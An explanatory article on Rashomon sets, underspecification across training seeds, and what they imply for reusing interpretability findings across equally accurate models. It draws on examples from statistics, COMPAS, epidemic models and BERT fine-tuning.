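# Rashomon sets, underspecification and the universality hypothesis in interpretability

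## The question and the terms it needs

Interpretability research studies what neural networks learn and how they arrive at their outputs. Its mechanistic branch looks for the internal computation, or mechanism, behind a behaviour, often by studying a single trained network. Statistics and interpretability research have led to different expectations about when researchers can trust the resulting explanation for another network that performs equally well.

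Suppose two teams each train a language model, a network that predicts how a text continues. They use the same architecture, code and documents, but different seeds, the numbers that fix the random choices in a training run. Both models learn to complete sentences such as "After Anna and Tom left the office, Anna handed the keys to" with the right name, here "Tom", about 99 times in 100. The first team then spends months analyzing its model and finds a handful of components that detect the repeated name and copy the other one to the output. The question is what the second team can infer about its own model from this finding.

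This case closely resembles a real one. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied GPT-2 small, OpenAI's 2019 language model, and five models with the same architecture that share one training recipe and differ only in seed. On this kind of sentence, which tests what researchers call indirect object identification, the six models score between 98.9 and 99.8 per cent.

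The second team can be almost sure that its model's individual weights differ from those of the first team's model, because the two models started from different random weights. It does not know whether the models also differ in anything the first team described.

### Training, loss and the seed

A neural network computes an output from an input using a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, sets out the standard learning problem with a distribution over pairs (x, y) of an input and its correct output, a loss function, and a hypothesis class, which is the set of functions training can choose from. For a neural network, that class contains every function the architecture can compute as its weights vary. The loss function penalizes worse answers more heavily. For a language model, x is a stretch of text, y is the next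 token (a word or piece of a word), and the usual loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave y. The loss is 0.69 if the model gave the correct token a probability of 0.5, and 0.11 if it gave a probability of 0.9.

Training lowers the average of this penalty over n examples,

L(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where θ stands for all the weights together, f_θ for the function they define and ℓ for the loss on one example. The training program starts from random weights. It takes a small batch of examples, works out in which direction each weight would have to move for the loss to fall, moves all of them slightly that way, and goes on to the next batch.

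The loss L(θ) depends only on the model's outputs, so two settings of the weights that produce the same outputs have the same loss, even if they compute those outputs differently. (Some training recipes add a penalty on the size of the weights, which can differ between the two settings.) Ordinary programs can also compute the same outputs in different ways. For example, to decide whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones, one program could keep a single bit and flip it each time it reads a one, while another could count all the ones and check at the end whether the total is odd. Both give the same answer for every string, so no test of their answers can tell them apart.

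A model could also reach a low loss on the training examples by memorising them. Researchers therefore keep some examples out of training and measure held-out accuracy, the fraction of these that the trained model gets right. People usually call two models equally good when they have the same held-out accuracy.

A seed is the starting number from which a computer generates "random" numbers by a fixed rule, so the same seed always produces the same numbers. In most training runs, the seed determines the initial weights and the order of the training examples. *PolyPythias* (Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) presents a collection of language models from ten training runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. All the runs use the same code, data and training settings, and those at each size differ only in their seeds. However, the software shuffles whole documents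 before cutting the text into fixed-length sequences, so two runs receive the same documents but not the same sequences.

Independent runs train the same architecture on the same data and differ only in random choices such as the initial weights and the order of the data. Their scores are often close. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three runs of a model with 3 billion parameters, with different initial weights and data orders, averaged 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 on a set of test tasks. However, *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020) examined fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained model on a narrower task, and reported significant variation between runs, with initial weights and data order contributing about equally. Van der Wal and colleagues caution that conclusions about performance from a single run may mislead,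 and the same worry applies to an explanation that rests on one run.

### Neurons, directions and the parts of a transformer

The basic unit of a network is the neuron, which computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and applies a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The neuron's output for a given input is its activation. The activations of d neurons in a layer form a list of d numbers, which can be treated as a point, or vector, in d-dimensional space.

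Individual neurons are hard to interpret because one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. Researchers call this polysemanticity, and it has led many of them to look for directions in activation space instead. A direction is a fixed vector φ of length one, and its strength in an activation vector h is the dot product φ·h. For example, in a layer with two neurons, if φ = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (2, 1), the strength is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. Both neurons contribute to the strength, and neither alone determines it. A space of d dimensions has only d axes but can hold many more directions that are nearly perpendicular to each other, so a layer could in principle represent far more properties than it has neurons.

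Most current language models are transformers. A transformer first turns each token of the input into a vector. A stack of layers then updates the vector at every token position, and each layer does so by addition. If h_{ℓ−1} is the vector after layer ℓ−1, then, leaving out a rescaling step,

h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + (output of attention) + (output of the feed-forward layer).

The residual stream is a running sum. Every component takes its input from this sum and adds its output back, so researchers can split the final state into contributions from individual components.

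Attention moves information between positions. Each attention layer has several heads that work in parallel; GPT-2 small has twelve layers of twelve heads, or 144 in total. At each position, a head computes a query vector and takes its dot product with a key vector from every position up to that one. It converts these scores into weights that sum to one, then adds the weighted sum of the value vectors from those positions to the residual stream. In the sentence about Anna and Tom, a head could move information from "Tom" to the last word this way. The feed-forward layer (or multi-layer perceptron, MLP) works on each position separately. It expands the vector into a larger set of neurons, applies the nonlinear function, and maps the result back to the original size. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the residual stream into a probability for each possible next token.

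No operation in the residual stream singles out individual coordinates, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field. One could rotate the whole space and adjust the weights around it to match without changing the computation. Coordinate 300 in the second team's model therefore has no reason to correspond to coordinate 300 in the first team's, even if both models represent exactly the same properties. The neurons inside a feed-forward layer do have individual meaning for the computation, since the nonlinear function acts on each separately, but their numbering is arbitrary.

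### What an explanation can be

Input attribution methods explain a model's output by scoring how much each word of a sentence or each pixel of an image influenced it. A saliency map, for example, shows how strongly the output would respond to a small change in each pixel. For the sentence about Anna and Tom, an attribution method might give high scores to the names and a low one to "office". Barez and colleagues note that these scores do not show how the model processes the inputs, and that different attribution methods can give substantially different explanations of the same prediction.

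Other explanations name the features that a network represents. For example, a model may extract "animal", "pet" and "has four legs" from the token "dog" (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024, *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*). A common method is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property from the network's activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it.

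Definitions of a feature vary in strictness. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) defines features as directions in activation space that correspond to interpretable concepts. Barez and colleagues also allow other geometric shapes, but require that the feature causally affect behaviour involving the concept. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists the nature of features among the field's most significant open questions. Two teams with different definitions could agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether their models share a feature.

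The most demanding explanations identify a circuit, a subgraph of the network's components and connections that carries out a specific behaviour. Its nodes may be attention heads, feed-forward layers or features, and its edges are the paths along which information passes between them. Rai and colleagues give the example of a circuit of two attention heads that continues repeated text. Suppose the name "Dursley", which the model splits into the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley", appeared earlier in a text, and the latest token is again "D". One head records, at the position of "urs", that the preceding token was "D". A later head, the induction head, uses this record to find "urs" and raises its probability as the next token.

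One of these explanations can hold for a second model when another does not. Both models in the opening case might depend on the repeated name, and both might have a direction that represents "this name has occurred before", but they might use different numbers of heads, in different layers and with different connections, to do the copying. Then the first team's list of important words would be correct for the second model, but the team's circuit diagram would not. Any claim that two networks work "the same way" therefore needs to specify the level of description.

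### Ablation and patching

To test whether a component matters, researchers interfere with it and look at what changes. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) defines the procedure formally. The model runs on an input x and computes its components in order, A₀(x), A₁(x) and so on. At component Aᵢ, the researcher replaces Aᵢ(x) with a chosen value a, and the model computes the remaining components using that value. Methods differ mainly in how they choose a. Zero ablation sets it to zero, mean ablation sets it to the component's average over a dataset, and activation patching takes it from a run of the same model on a different input.

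*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives an example in which a model continues "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome" and "The Louvre is in" with "Paris". The experimenter runs the Louvre prompt and stores the activations, then runs the Colosseum prompt with one component's activation replaced by its stored value. If the prediction shifts from Rome towards Paris, that component carries information about the landmark. The choice of the other prompt determines what the experiment can detect. Replacing the Louvre prompt with an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence would locate where the model represents the language of the text. Ablation doesn't allow this control, because it removes everything the component carries at once.

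Patching an activation from the altered prompt into the original run tests whether the component is necessary for the behaviour, while patching the original activation into the altered run tests whether the component is sufficient to restore it. Heimersheim and Nanda use a hypothetical circuit to show that the two tests can give different results. If component C produces the answer only when both A and B supply the right signal, corrupting A alone breaks the behaviour, but restoring A alone does not bring it back. If either signal is enough for C, the results reverse. Real models contain circuits of this second kind. In indirect object identification, ablating a head that copies the correct name can activate a backup head, which makes the first head look less important than it was.

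The corresponding test for a whole circuit is to overwrite everything outside it and check whether the behaviour remains. The circuit's faithfulness is how closely it then reproduces the full network's behaviour. High faithfulness holds only for the prompts in the experiment, and Heimersheim and Nanda point out that the test does not show that the circuit is the smallest one that suffices.

The replacement values can also distort the results. An activation of zero may never occur in normal operation, so the model may fail because its internal state is abnormal rather than because it lacks the component's contribution. Averages have a milder form of the same problem. Rai and colleagues cite activations that lie on a circle, whose mean is the centre, a point that no input produces. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that changing the metric and the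 way the input is corrupted could lead to different interpretability results on language models. Two teams that use different tests may therefore report different circuits for reasons unrelated to their models.

### Two expectations

One might expect the first team's explanation not to carry over to the second team's model. Many models can fit the same data almost equally well while relying on different things. Statisticians call the set of all models within a stated tolerance of the best loss a Rashomon set, and the two teams may have different members of that set.

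The universality hypothesis is that analogous features and circuits form across different networks and tasks. Networks with the same architecture, data and task are subject to the same constraints, which is a reason to expect them to form similar features and circuits.

The answer affects where interpretability researchers should direct their effort. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) argues that if the hypothesis is true, work on small or single models may generalise to the models people care about, and that if it is false, researchers may be wasting much of their effort and should study those models directly or build tools that automate the work. Rai and colleagues observe that many studies of features and circuits have used only toy or small language models. They add that without universality, each uninterpreted model would need a significant amount of independent work for each task.

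## Rashomon sets: many models with nearly the same accuracy

A class of models often contains many members with about the same lowest error, each giving a different account of the data. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, called this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's film *Rashomon* (1950). In the film, four people testify about the same crime and report the same facts, but tell very different stories about what happened.

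Most statisticians of Breiman's day assumed that a simple formula had produced their data, fitted it, and used its coefficients to judge which variables mattered. Breiman objected to this practice and preferred what he called algorithmic models, such as neural networks, which can be used without assuming a formula for how the data arose and are judged by how well they predict new cases. The Rashomon effect was one of his main arguments. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) summarizes his point that if many formulas fit equally well, a good fit cannot show which of them generated the data.

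### Five variables out of thirty

Breiman's simplest example is a linear regression limited to five of thirty available variables. There are about 140,000 ways to choose the five. An analyst usually keeps the choice with the smallest sum of squared errors, but many others generally have a sum within 1 per cent of the smallest. Breiman wrote out three such equations as an illustration. They use fourteen different variables, and the only variable that two of them share has a coefficient of −0.6 in one and −13.2 in the other. An analyst who had found just one of the three would have reported its five variables as the important ones, and could not have told from its error rate that other sets of variables fit about as well.

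Decision trees and neural networks behave the same way. Breiman found that removing a random 2 to 3 per cent of his training data could produce a quite different decision tree with almost the same test error. He also trained a small neural network 100 times on simple three-dimensional data, with new random initial weights each time, and found 32 distinct minima of the loss. Their test errors were about equal, and each gave a different picture of the data. He mentioned this experiment only in passing and did not explain how he compared the pictures.

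Breiman's fullest case is a set of records on 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom died, with 19 variables for each. An earlier analysis had named four variables as important. The statisticians Diaconis and Efron repeated the selection on 500 random resamples of the data and concluded that nobody should take the list too seriously, because none of the four came up in more than 60 per cent of the resamples. Breiman trained a random forest, a large collection of decision trees that vote, and scrambled the values of each variable in turn to see how much the error rose. Variables 12 and 17 stood out. A forest with either one alone had an error of 14.3 per cent, and a forest with both did no better. The two were highly correlated, so a model that used one gained little from the other, and neither could appear in most of the resamples. Yet one or the other appeared in seven of the ten selections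 that Diaconis and Efron had listed.

Breiman concluded that a good fit does not justify trusting one model's list of important variables, and he suggested averaging over many competing models. He still advised finding the most accurate predictor and then studying it, because he associated higher accuracy with more reliable information about the underlying process. In the hepatitis data, this counts against logistic regression, whose error of 17.4 per cent was well above the random forest's 12.3 per cent and only slightly better than the 20.6 per cent from predicting that every patient survives. The advice does not help in choosing between equally accurate models.

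### The formal definition

Let F be the class of models under consideration, L the loss, and f\* the member of F with the lowest loss. For a tolerance ε ≥ 0, the Rashomon set is

R(ε) = { f ∈ F : L(f) ≤ L(f\*) + ε }.

Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, use this definition with the training loss. They also define a "true" set that uses the expected loss over all possible data, which nobody can compute, and an "anchored" set that replaces the right-hand side with a fixed threshold. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, measure the tolerance from the loss of a reference model chosen in advance, such as a rule that a hospital already uses. No reference model in F can have a lower loss than f\*, so their set always contains the one defined above.

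The tolerance can also be relative to the best loss. Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, trained 85 models of six kinds on each of two tabular datasets and kept those whose mean squared error was within 15 per cent of the best. On California house prices, the best error was 0.200, so the cut-off was 0.230 and 16 models qualified. On red wine ratings, the best error was 0.282, the cut-off was about 0.324, and 27 models qualified. An absolute tolerance of 0.03 would have given the same cut-off for the houses but a stricter one for the wine. As the best loss approaches zero, a relative tolerance shrinks with it, but an absolute tolerance still admits models whose loss is many times the best.

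Changing the model class F can matter more than changing the tolerance ε. All 16 models that qualified on the house-price data came from one family, boosting, which builds small decision trees in sequence so that each corrects the errors of those before it. The linear models were too inaccurate to qualify. If the pool had held only linear models, the cutoff would have been based on the best of them, and a different set of explanations would have counted as equally good. Widening the class can therefore remove models from the set as well as add them, because it can lower the best loss.

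For neural networks, it also matters whether F is a set of functions or a set of weight settings. Two networks that produce the same outputs through different internal computations implement the same function, but researchers who study circuits have to treat them as two models. A Rashomon set of functions can therefore be small even when the corresponding set of networks contains many different mechanisms.

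### Two inputs that are always equal

Models with the same loss can have very different explanations. Suppose a model receives two inputs that always have the same value, x₁ = x₂ = x, and the correct output is also x. Let F be the set of linear models f(x₁, x₂) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. On these data the output is (w₁ + w₂)x, so every model with w₁ + w₂ = 1 predicts the output perfectly. The weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (3, −2) all satisfy this condition, and w₁ can be any number.

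An experiment that scrambles x₁ does not settle what the weights leave open. Suppose x has mean 0 and variance 1, and an analyst replaces x₁ with its value from another randomly chosen case. The error on one case becomes w₁(x′ − x), where x′ is the replacement, so the average squared error rises from zero to 2w₁². This measurement is correct for each model, but it differs between models because w₁ does.

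| Weights (w₁, w₂) | Squared error after scrambling x₁ | After scrambling x₂ | After replacing both with the same x′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| (3, −2) | 18 | 8 | 2 |

The last column is the same for every perfect model, so a claim about the importance of the pair holds for all of them, while a claim about x₁ alone may hold for one and fail for another. Fisher and colleagues propose another measure for inputs that carry overlapping information. It scrambles x₁ only among cases with the same value of x₂, which isolates what x₁ adds to x₂. Here x₁ adds nothing, so every perfect model again gets the same score, zero. Breiman's variables 12 and 17 are a less extreme case, since they were highly correlated but not identical.

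### The range of a variable's importance

Fisher and colleagues turned the scrambling experiment into a statement about the whole set. For a single model, they define its reliance on a variable as

MR(f) = (expected loss with the variable scrambled) / (expected loss without scrambling).

A value of 1 means the model does not rely on the variable, and a value of 2 means the model's loss doubles. (The ratio is undefined for a model with zero loss, so the table above gives the error itself.) Model class reliance is the range from the smallest to the largest MR(f) among the models in R(ε). If the lower end is high, every good model in the class relies heavily on the variable. If the upper end is close to 1, analysts can drop the variable with little increase in loss. The range covers every model in the set, whichever algorithm produced it.

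They applied the measure to COMPAS, a commercial program with a secret formula that scores defendants' risk of reoffending for American courts. The data covered 3,373 defendants in Broward County, Florida. The models predicted the program's score for violent reoffending, so the results concern that score rather than actual reoffending. F was a flexible class of regressions that predict a score from a defendant's similarity to stored cases, and the tolerance was 10 per cent of the estimated loss.

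Reliance on race and sex together ranged from 1.00 to 1.56. Reliance on age, number of prior offences and whether the current charge was a felony ranged from 1.77 to 3.61. The ranges do not overlap, so every good model in the class relies more on the second group of variables than on race and sex. A single model could not have supported this conclusion. The reference model's reliance on race and sex was 1.09, but this does not limit how much another equally good model might rely on them.

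Extending the result to COMPAS itself requires assuming that the class contains a good model that relies on these variables as much as COMPAS does. In simulations, Fisher and colleagues found that their intervals still worked when the mismatch between the model class and the true relationship was moderate but failed when it was large. They also point out that prior convictions may act as a proxy for race because arrest rates differ between groups. Scrambling the race column leaves that proxy intact, so a reliance of 1.00 on race does not show that the score is free of racial information.

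The method gives an explanation that holds for every good model, which is what the second team in the opening case would want. However, the explanation is a range, and it concerns the models' inputs rather than their internal computations. The range is also hard to compute. Fisher and colleagues gave procedures for linear and kernel models and left neural networks as an open problem.

### How much of the class is good

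Model class reliance measures how far the good models can differ. Semenova and colleagues measure how common good models are with the Rashomon ratio, which is the volume of the Rashomon set divided by the volume of F. If F is finite and every model counts equally, the ratio is the fraction of models in F that are good.

The ratio depends heavily on the range of weights F allows. In the example with two equal inputs, a tolerance of 0.01 admits every model whose weights sum to between 0.9 and 1.1. If each weight can lie between −1 and 1, these models fill 5 per cent of the area of F. If each can lie between −10 and 10, they fill just under 1 per cent, even though the task and the data are the same.

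Semenova and colleagues use the Rashomon ratio to argue that a large Rashomon set probably contains a simple model. Suppose a complex class has 100,000 models, 1 per cent of them good, and a simpler class consists of 526 models drawn from it at random. The chance that the draw misses all 1,000 good models is about 0.5 per cent. An analyst can then search only the simpler class, and with at least 99 per cent probability the result will come close to the best complex model. If only 0.1 per cent of the complex class is good, the simpler class needs 5,156 models for the same guarantee.

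Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that random drawing is an artificial way to choose simple models. Their second argument instead assumes that the loss changes smoothly and that every complex model has a simple one close to it. Both arguments concern the true Rashomon set, so nobody can check in advance that they apply to a given problem. The experimental support comes from 52 public data sets. In all of them, as the researchers allowed deeper decision trees or higher-degree polynomials, the best training loss fell at first while the Rashomon ratio rose or held steady. Then the loss stayed nearly constant and the ratio fell, because the model class was growing without getting better.

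### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Cynthia Rudin, a co-author of both papers, argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models* (2019) that people who make high-stakes decisions, such as judges and doctors, should not rely on an opaque model with a separate explanation attached, because the explanation can misrepresent what the model computes. She reasoned that if the set of accurate models is large, it probably contains one that people can read directly, and that they should find and use it. Breiman had seen the same multiplicity, but he thought that accuracy and simplicity were in conflict, and he graded random forests A+ for prediction and F for interpretability.

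Finding the readable model can be hard because the search for an optimal sparse model is sometimes computationally intractable. Semenova and colleagues suggest first running several standard algorithms on the data, which takes little computation. If all of them perform about equally well, the Rashomon set may be large and the search may be worth the effort.

Critics reply that this case rests mainly on tabular data, where each column has a clear meaning, such as age or number of prior offences. The 52 data sets fit that description, and Rudin's 2019 claim that simple models match complex ones was about structured data with meaningful variables. A single pixel or token carries much less meaning. For language models, the argument would need a class of readable models that comes close to a transformer's loss, and results on tables give no reason to expect one. *Amazing Things Come From Having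 Many Good Models* (Rudin et al., 2024) focuses particularly on tabular problems with noisy outcomes. It also puts more weight on what people can do with the whole set, such as choosing a fairer model without losing accuracy or reporting a variable's importance across all good models.

Where Rudin's advice works, it removes the need to explain the opaque model. However, the readable model does not itself explain the opaque one, because two models in the same Rashomon set may rely on different variables.

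### Size, predictions and explanations can come apart

Two equally accurate models can also make errors on different cases. Marx, Calmon and Ustun introduced two measures of this predictive multiplicity in 2020. Ambiguity is the share of cases whose prediction could change by choosing another model from the set. Discrepancy is the largest share that could change by switching to any single one of those models. Suppose the model in use has two equally accurate competitors, and on 1,000 cases the first gives a different prediction on 20 and the second on 30 others. The ambiguity is then 5 per cent and the discrepancy 3 per cent.

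In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, which has not yet passed peer review, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) used neural networks to test whether a larger Rashomon set brings more disagreement of every kind. Their data were three tabular data sets (spoken letters, handwritten digits and simulated waveforms) and two sets of small images, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. For each data set, they trained pools of 100 networks under four conditions. The networks in a pool differed only in their initial weights, only in the order of the training examples, only in dropout (which switches off randomly chosen neurons at each training step), or in all three. They repeated this with four batch sizes, training 8,000 networks in total.

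In each pool, the Rashomon set consisted of the networks whose test accuracy was within ε of the pool's best, with ε between 0.1 and 3 percentage points. The researchers counted the networks in the set and measured the ambiguity of their predictions. To compare explanations, they took pairs of networks that predicted the same class for an input, scored the input's features with four attribution methods, and calculated the share of top-scoring features the two networks had in common.

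On the tabular data, pools that differed only in initial weights usually had the smallest Rashomon sets, because their accuracies were more spread out. On the spoken letters with a batch size of 32, the standard deviation of accuracy was 1.6 points, against 0.9 when only dropout varied, with an average accuracy of about 86 per cent in both. Yet these small sets had the highest ambiguity and generally the lowest overlap between attributions. Varying the data order or dropout produced larger sets whose members agreed more in their predictions and attributions. Size alone would have had the opposite effect on ambiguity, because adding a model to a set can never reduce it. Varying everything at once gave results close to those from varying the initial weights alone.

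The results were different for images. On CIFAR-10, the standard deviations of accuracy were at most 0.5 percentage points, but ambiguity, the share of images on which at least two networks in the set disagree, reached about 50 per cent. On Fashion-MNIST it typically stayed below 20 per cent. Two networks that are each about 86 per cent accurate can disagree on at most about 28 per cent of images, but ambiguity can be higher because it counts disagreements between any two networks in the set. The source of randomness affected the attributions less than it had on the tabular data, and raising the tolerance barely changed how much they overlapped, even where it greatly enlarged the set.

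So explanations have to be compared directly, because neither the number of good models nor the agreement of their predictions shows how similar their explanations are. This is the study's most important finding for someone who wants to reuse an explanation, since people usually check accuracy and predictions. A small set here means that few of 100 runs came close to the best run, not that few good networks exist, and Apicella and colleagues say that their pools do not approximate the full Rashomon set. In the pools that varied only data order or dropout, all 100 networks also started from the same initial weights, so those results describe networks trained from a single starting point.

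Differences between attributions are also weaker evidence than they look. Apicella and colleagues caution that low overlap does not prove that two networks use different causal mechanisms. Experiments by Spieker and colleagues support this caution. They compared two popular attribution methods, LIME, which fits a simple linear model around a single input, and SHAP, which divides a prediction among the input features. With SHAP, the top feature differed between pairs of models from the Rashomon set in 10 per cent of comparisons on the house price data and 12 per cent on the wine data. With LIME, the figures for the same models were 3 per cent and less than 1 per cent. When the top features differed, the researchers tested whether each model was more sensitive to its own top feature than the other model was. With SHAP, pairs failed this test in 76 per cent of cases on the house price data and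 66 per cent on the wine data. Many of the apparent differences between models may therefore come from the attribution method. Spieker and colleagues note that such weak disagreement is uncommon in the literature and that the two data sets are fairly simple.

### Models that exist and models that training finds

The formal Rashomon set contains every model in F that meets the threshold, including models that no training run would produce. Fisher and colleagues' range is therefore valid for any training algorithm, but it may be much wider than the range that a particular algorithm yields. Apicella and colleagues' pools have the opposite limitation, because they contain only the models that one training recipe reached in 100 attempts.

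The definition does not assign probabilities to the members of the set, although the seed and the training procedure make some far more likely than others. In the example with two equal inputs, gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount at every step, so the difference between them never changes. A run that starts at (0.3, −0.1) ends at (0.7, 0.3), and no run with small initial weights ends at (3, −2), even though that model's loss is also zero.

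## Underspecification: what the training procedure leaves to chance

A training run returns only one of the many good models in its class. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models with similar loss on new data of the same kind. These models may behave differently on other kinds of data, but a held-out test does not reveal those differences, and arbitrary choices such as the random seed determine which model the user gets.

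Unlike the Rashomon set, underspecification also depends on how the training procedure searches the model class, so changing the procedure can remove underspecification without changing the Rashomon set.

### Two runs of a linear model

In the linear model with two equal inputs, the average squared error is (w₁ + w₂ − 1)². Its derivative with respect to either weight is 2(w₁ + w₂ − 1), which is why gradient descent, with step size η, makes the same change to both:

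w₁ ← w₁ − 2η(w₁ + w₂ − 1)

w₂ ← w₂ − 2η(w₁ + w₂ − 1).

The difference w₁ − w₂ therefore stays fixed, while each step multiplies the distance between w₁ + w₂ and 1 by 1 − 4η. With η = 0.1, the run from (0.3, −0.1) moves to (0.46, 0.06) after one step and converges to (0.7, 0.3). A run from (−0.2, 0.4) converges to (0.2, 0.8).

Both models make perfect predictions on the training data and on any held-out data in which the two inputs are equal. But on the input (1, −1), the first predicts 0.4 and the second predicts −0.6. An analyst who studied only the first run would report that the model relies mainly on x₁, which is not true of the second.

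Weight decay, a penalty λ(w₁² + w₂²) added to the loss, removes the difference. Each step multiplies w₁ − w₂ by 1 − 2ηλ, and every run converges to w₁ = w₂ = 1/(2 + λ), or 0.4975 for λ = 0.01. All runs then predict 0 on (1, −1), and an explanation of one holds for the others. With η = 0.1, the error in the sum falls by about 40 per cent per step, but the difference between the weights takes about 350 steps to halve, so a run that stopped as soon as its loss levelled off would keep most of its initial difference.

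Starting every run at (0, 0) would also make the runs agree, at (0.5, 0.5). Neither remedy shows that equal weights are right, since the two inputs are equal in every training example. In larger models, other random choices remain. D'Amour and colleagues analysed a network whose first layer has fixed random weights and whose second layer takes the smallest weights that fit the data. Two such networks with different first layers have the same held-out error, but a small shift in the inputs, chosen to harm one of them, roughly triples its error and barely affects the other.

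### Epidemics and genes

An epidemic model can have the same problem. In the standard model that D'Amour and colleagues used, β is the rate at which infected people pass on the disease and D is the average number of days they remain infectious. While almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D. Early case counts determine this rate, but not β and D separately. For example, β = 1.2 with D = 1 and β = 0.25 with D = 20 both give growth of 0.2 per day, but the share of the population infected at the peak is about 1.5 per cent with the first pair and about 48 per cent with the second.

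D'Amour and colleagues fitted the model to simulated early infections by gradient descent, changing only the starting value of D between runs. The fits matched the observed data equally well, but their predicted peaks could differ by orders of magnitude. Epidemiologists address this with other evidence, such as measurements of how long patients carry the virus.

Some genetic variants occur together so often that they are nearly equal as model inputs, so analysts often group them and keep one from each group. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 linear models of eye pressure from British health records, each with a different choice of variants from the groups. The models had similar errors on held-out British participants, but their errors varied much more on participants classed as non-British. The rank correlation between the two sets of errors was only 0.135, so choosing the best model on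 the British data would have done little to find one that worked well for the other group.

### Overfitting, distribution shift and stress tests

An overfitted model does well on its training examples and worse on held-out ones, so ordinary held-out testing detects the problem. Underspecified procedures return models that pass this test.

Distribution shift, a difference between the training data and the data a model is used on, can cause failures without any underspecification. D'Amour and colleagues call these structural failures, and cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink doctors had used to mark suspicious lesions. The ink carried real information about the diagnosis, so using it improved held-out accuracy, and retraining with another seed would be expected to produce the same fault. When the cause is underspecification, retrained models fail to different degrees, and some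 may not fail at all.

The researchers therefore trained each model several times and confirmed that the held-out scores were close. They then ran stress tests, which probe behaviour that the held-out test does not cover. A stress test can compare accuracy between groups of people, use altered or newly collected data, or change one detail of an input to check whether the output changes as it should. A fall in accuracy across all runs points to harder data or a structural failure, while a wider spread between runs than on the held-out test points to underspecification.

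The image recognition experiments used 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, trained with different random seeds, and 30 copies of the larger BiT model, fine-tuned from one shared set of pretrained weights. The stress tests used ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of objects in unusual settings and positions, and corrupted versions of the usual ImageNet test images.

| Test | ResNet-50, mean accuracy (%) | Standard deviation between runs | BiT, mean accuracy (%) | Standard deviation between runs |
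|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9 | 0.1 | 86.2 | 0.1 |
| Pixelated | 19.7 | 2.4 | 55.5 | 0.8 |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 | 0.8 | 46.2 | 1.9 |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 | 0.3 | 72.3 | 0.2 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 | 0.2 | 52.0 | 0.5 |

Pixelation lowered the average ResNet-50's accuracy by about 56 points. That drop was common to all the runs, but pixelation also increased the standard deviation between them from 0.1 to 2.4 points, and this increase is due to underspecification. Altered brightness affected the spread much less, so the same training procedure can determine some behaviours and let others vary between runs. Accuracy on ordinary images gave little indication of which runs would be most accurate on corrupted ones.

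One medical example was a model trained on the records of 703,782 US Department of Veterans Affairs patients to predict acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead. Hospitals run routine blood tests in the morning and extra ones for patients who worry the staff, so the timing and selection of tests can indicate a patient's risk. The researchers trained 15 versions, with five seeds for each of three types of recurrent unit, which scored between 34.6 and 36.6 on a standard measure of prediction quality. When the researchers shifted the recorded times and removed tests that the diagnosis doesn't require, the scores fell and varied more between versions.

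Two versions of the model that differed only in random seed changed many of their decisions, mostly for different patients or at different times. In a preliminary experiment, a model trained without the time stamps predicted equally well on ordinary data. Accurate prediction therefore did not require the time stamps, and finding that one trained model uses them would not show that another does.

### One hundred copies of BERT

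McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) ran the best-known language experiment, reported in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. They fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. The model has to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The copies all started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the training examples and the initial weights of the small classifier on top.

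All 100 models scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent on the standard test, and on average two models gave the same label to 93.1 per cent of the examples. McCoy and colleagues then used HANS, a diagnostic test for models that rely on shortcuts. One shortcut is to treat a sentence as implying any other sentence made from its words. A model that does this wrongly labels "The doctor visited the lawyer" as implying "The lawyer visited the doctor". Accuracy on these subject-object swaps ranged from 0 to 66.2 per cent. Guessing would score 50 per cent, so a model that scored 0 was consistently applying the wrong rule.

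Most of the variation was in one of the six main categories of HANS, where the second sentence reuses words from the first in a different order but does not follow from it. Results in the other five were reasonably consistent. A researcher could have retrained the model many times, tested it on several kinds of sentence and still missed the disagreement.

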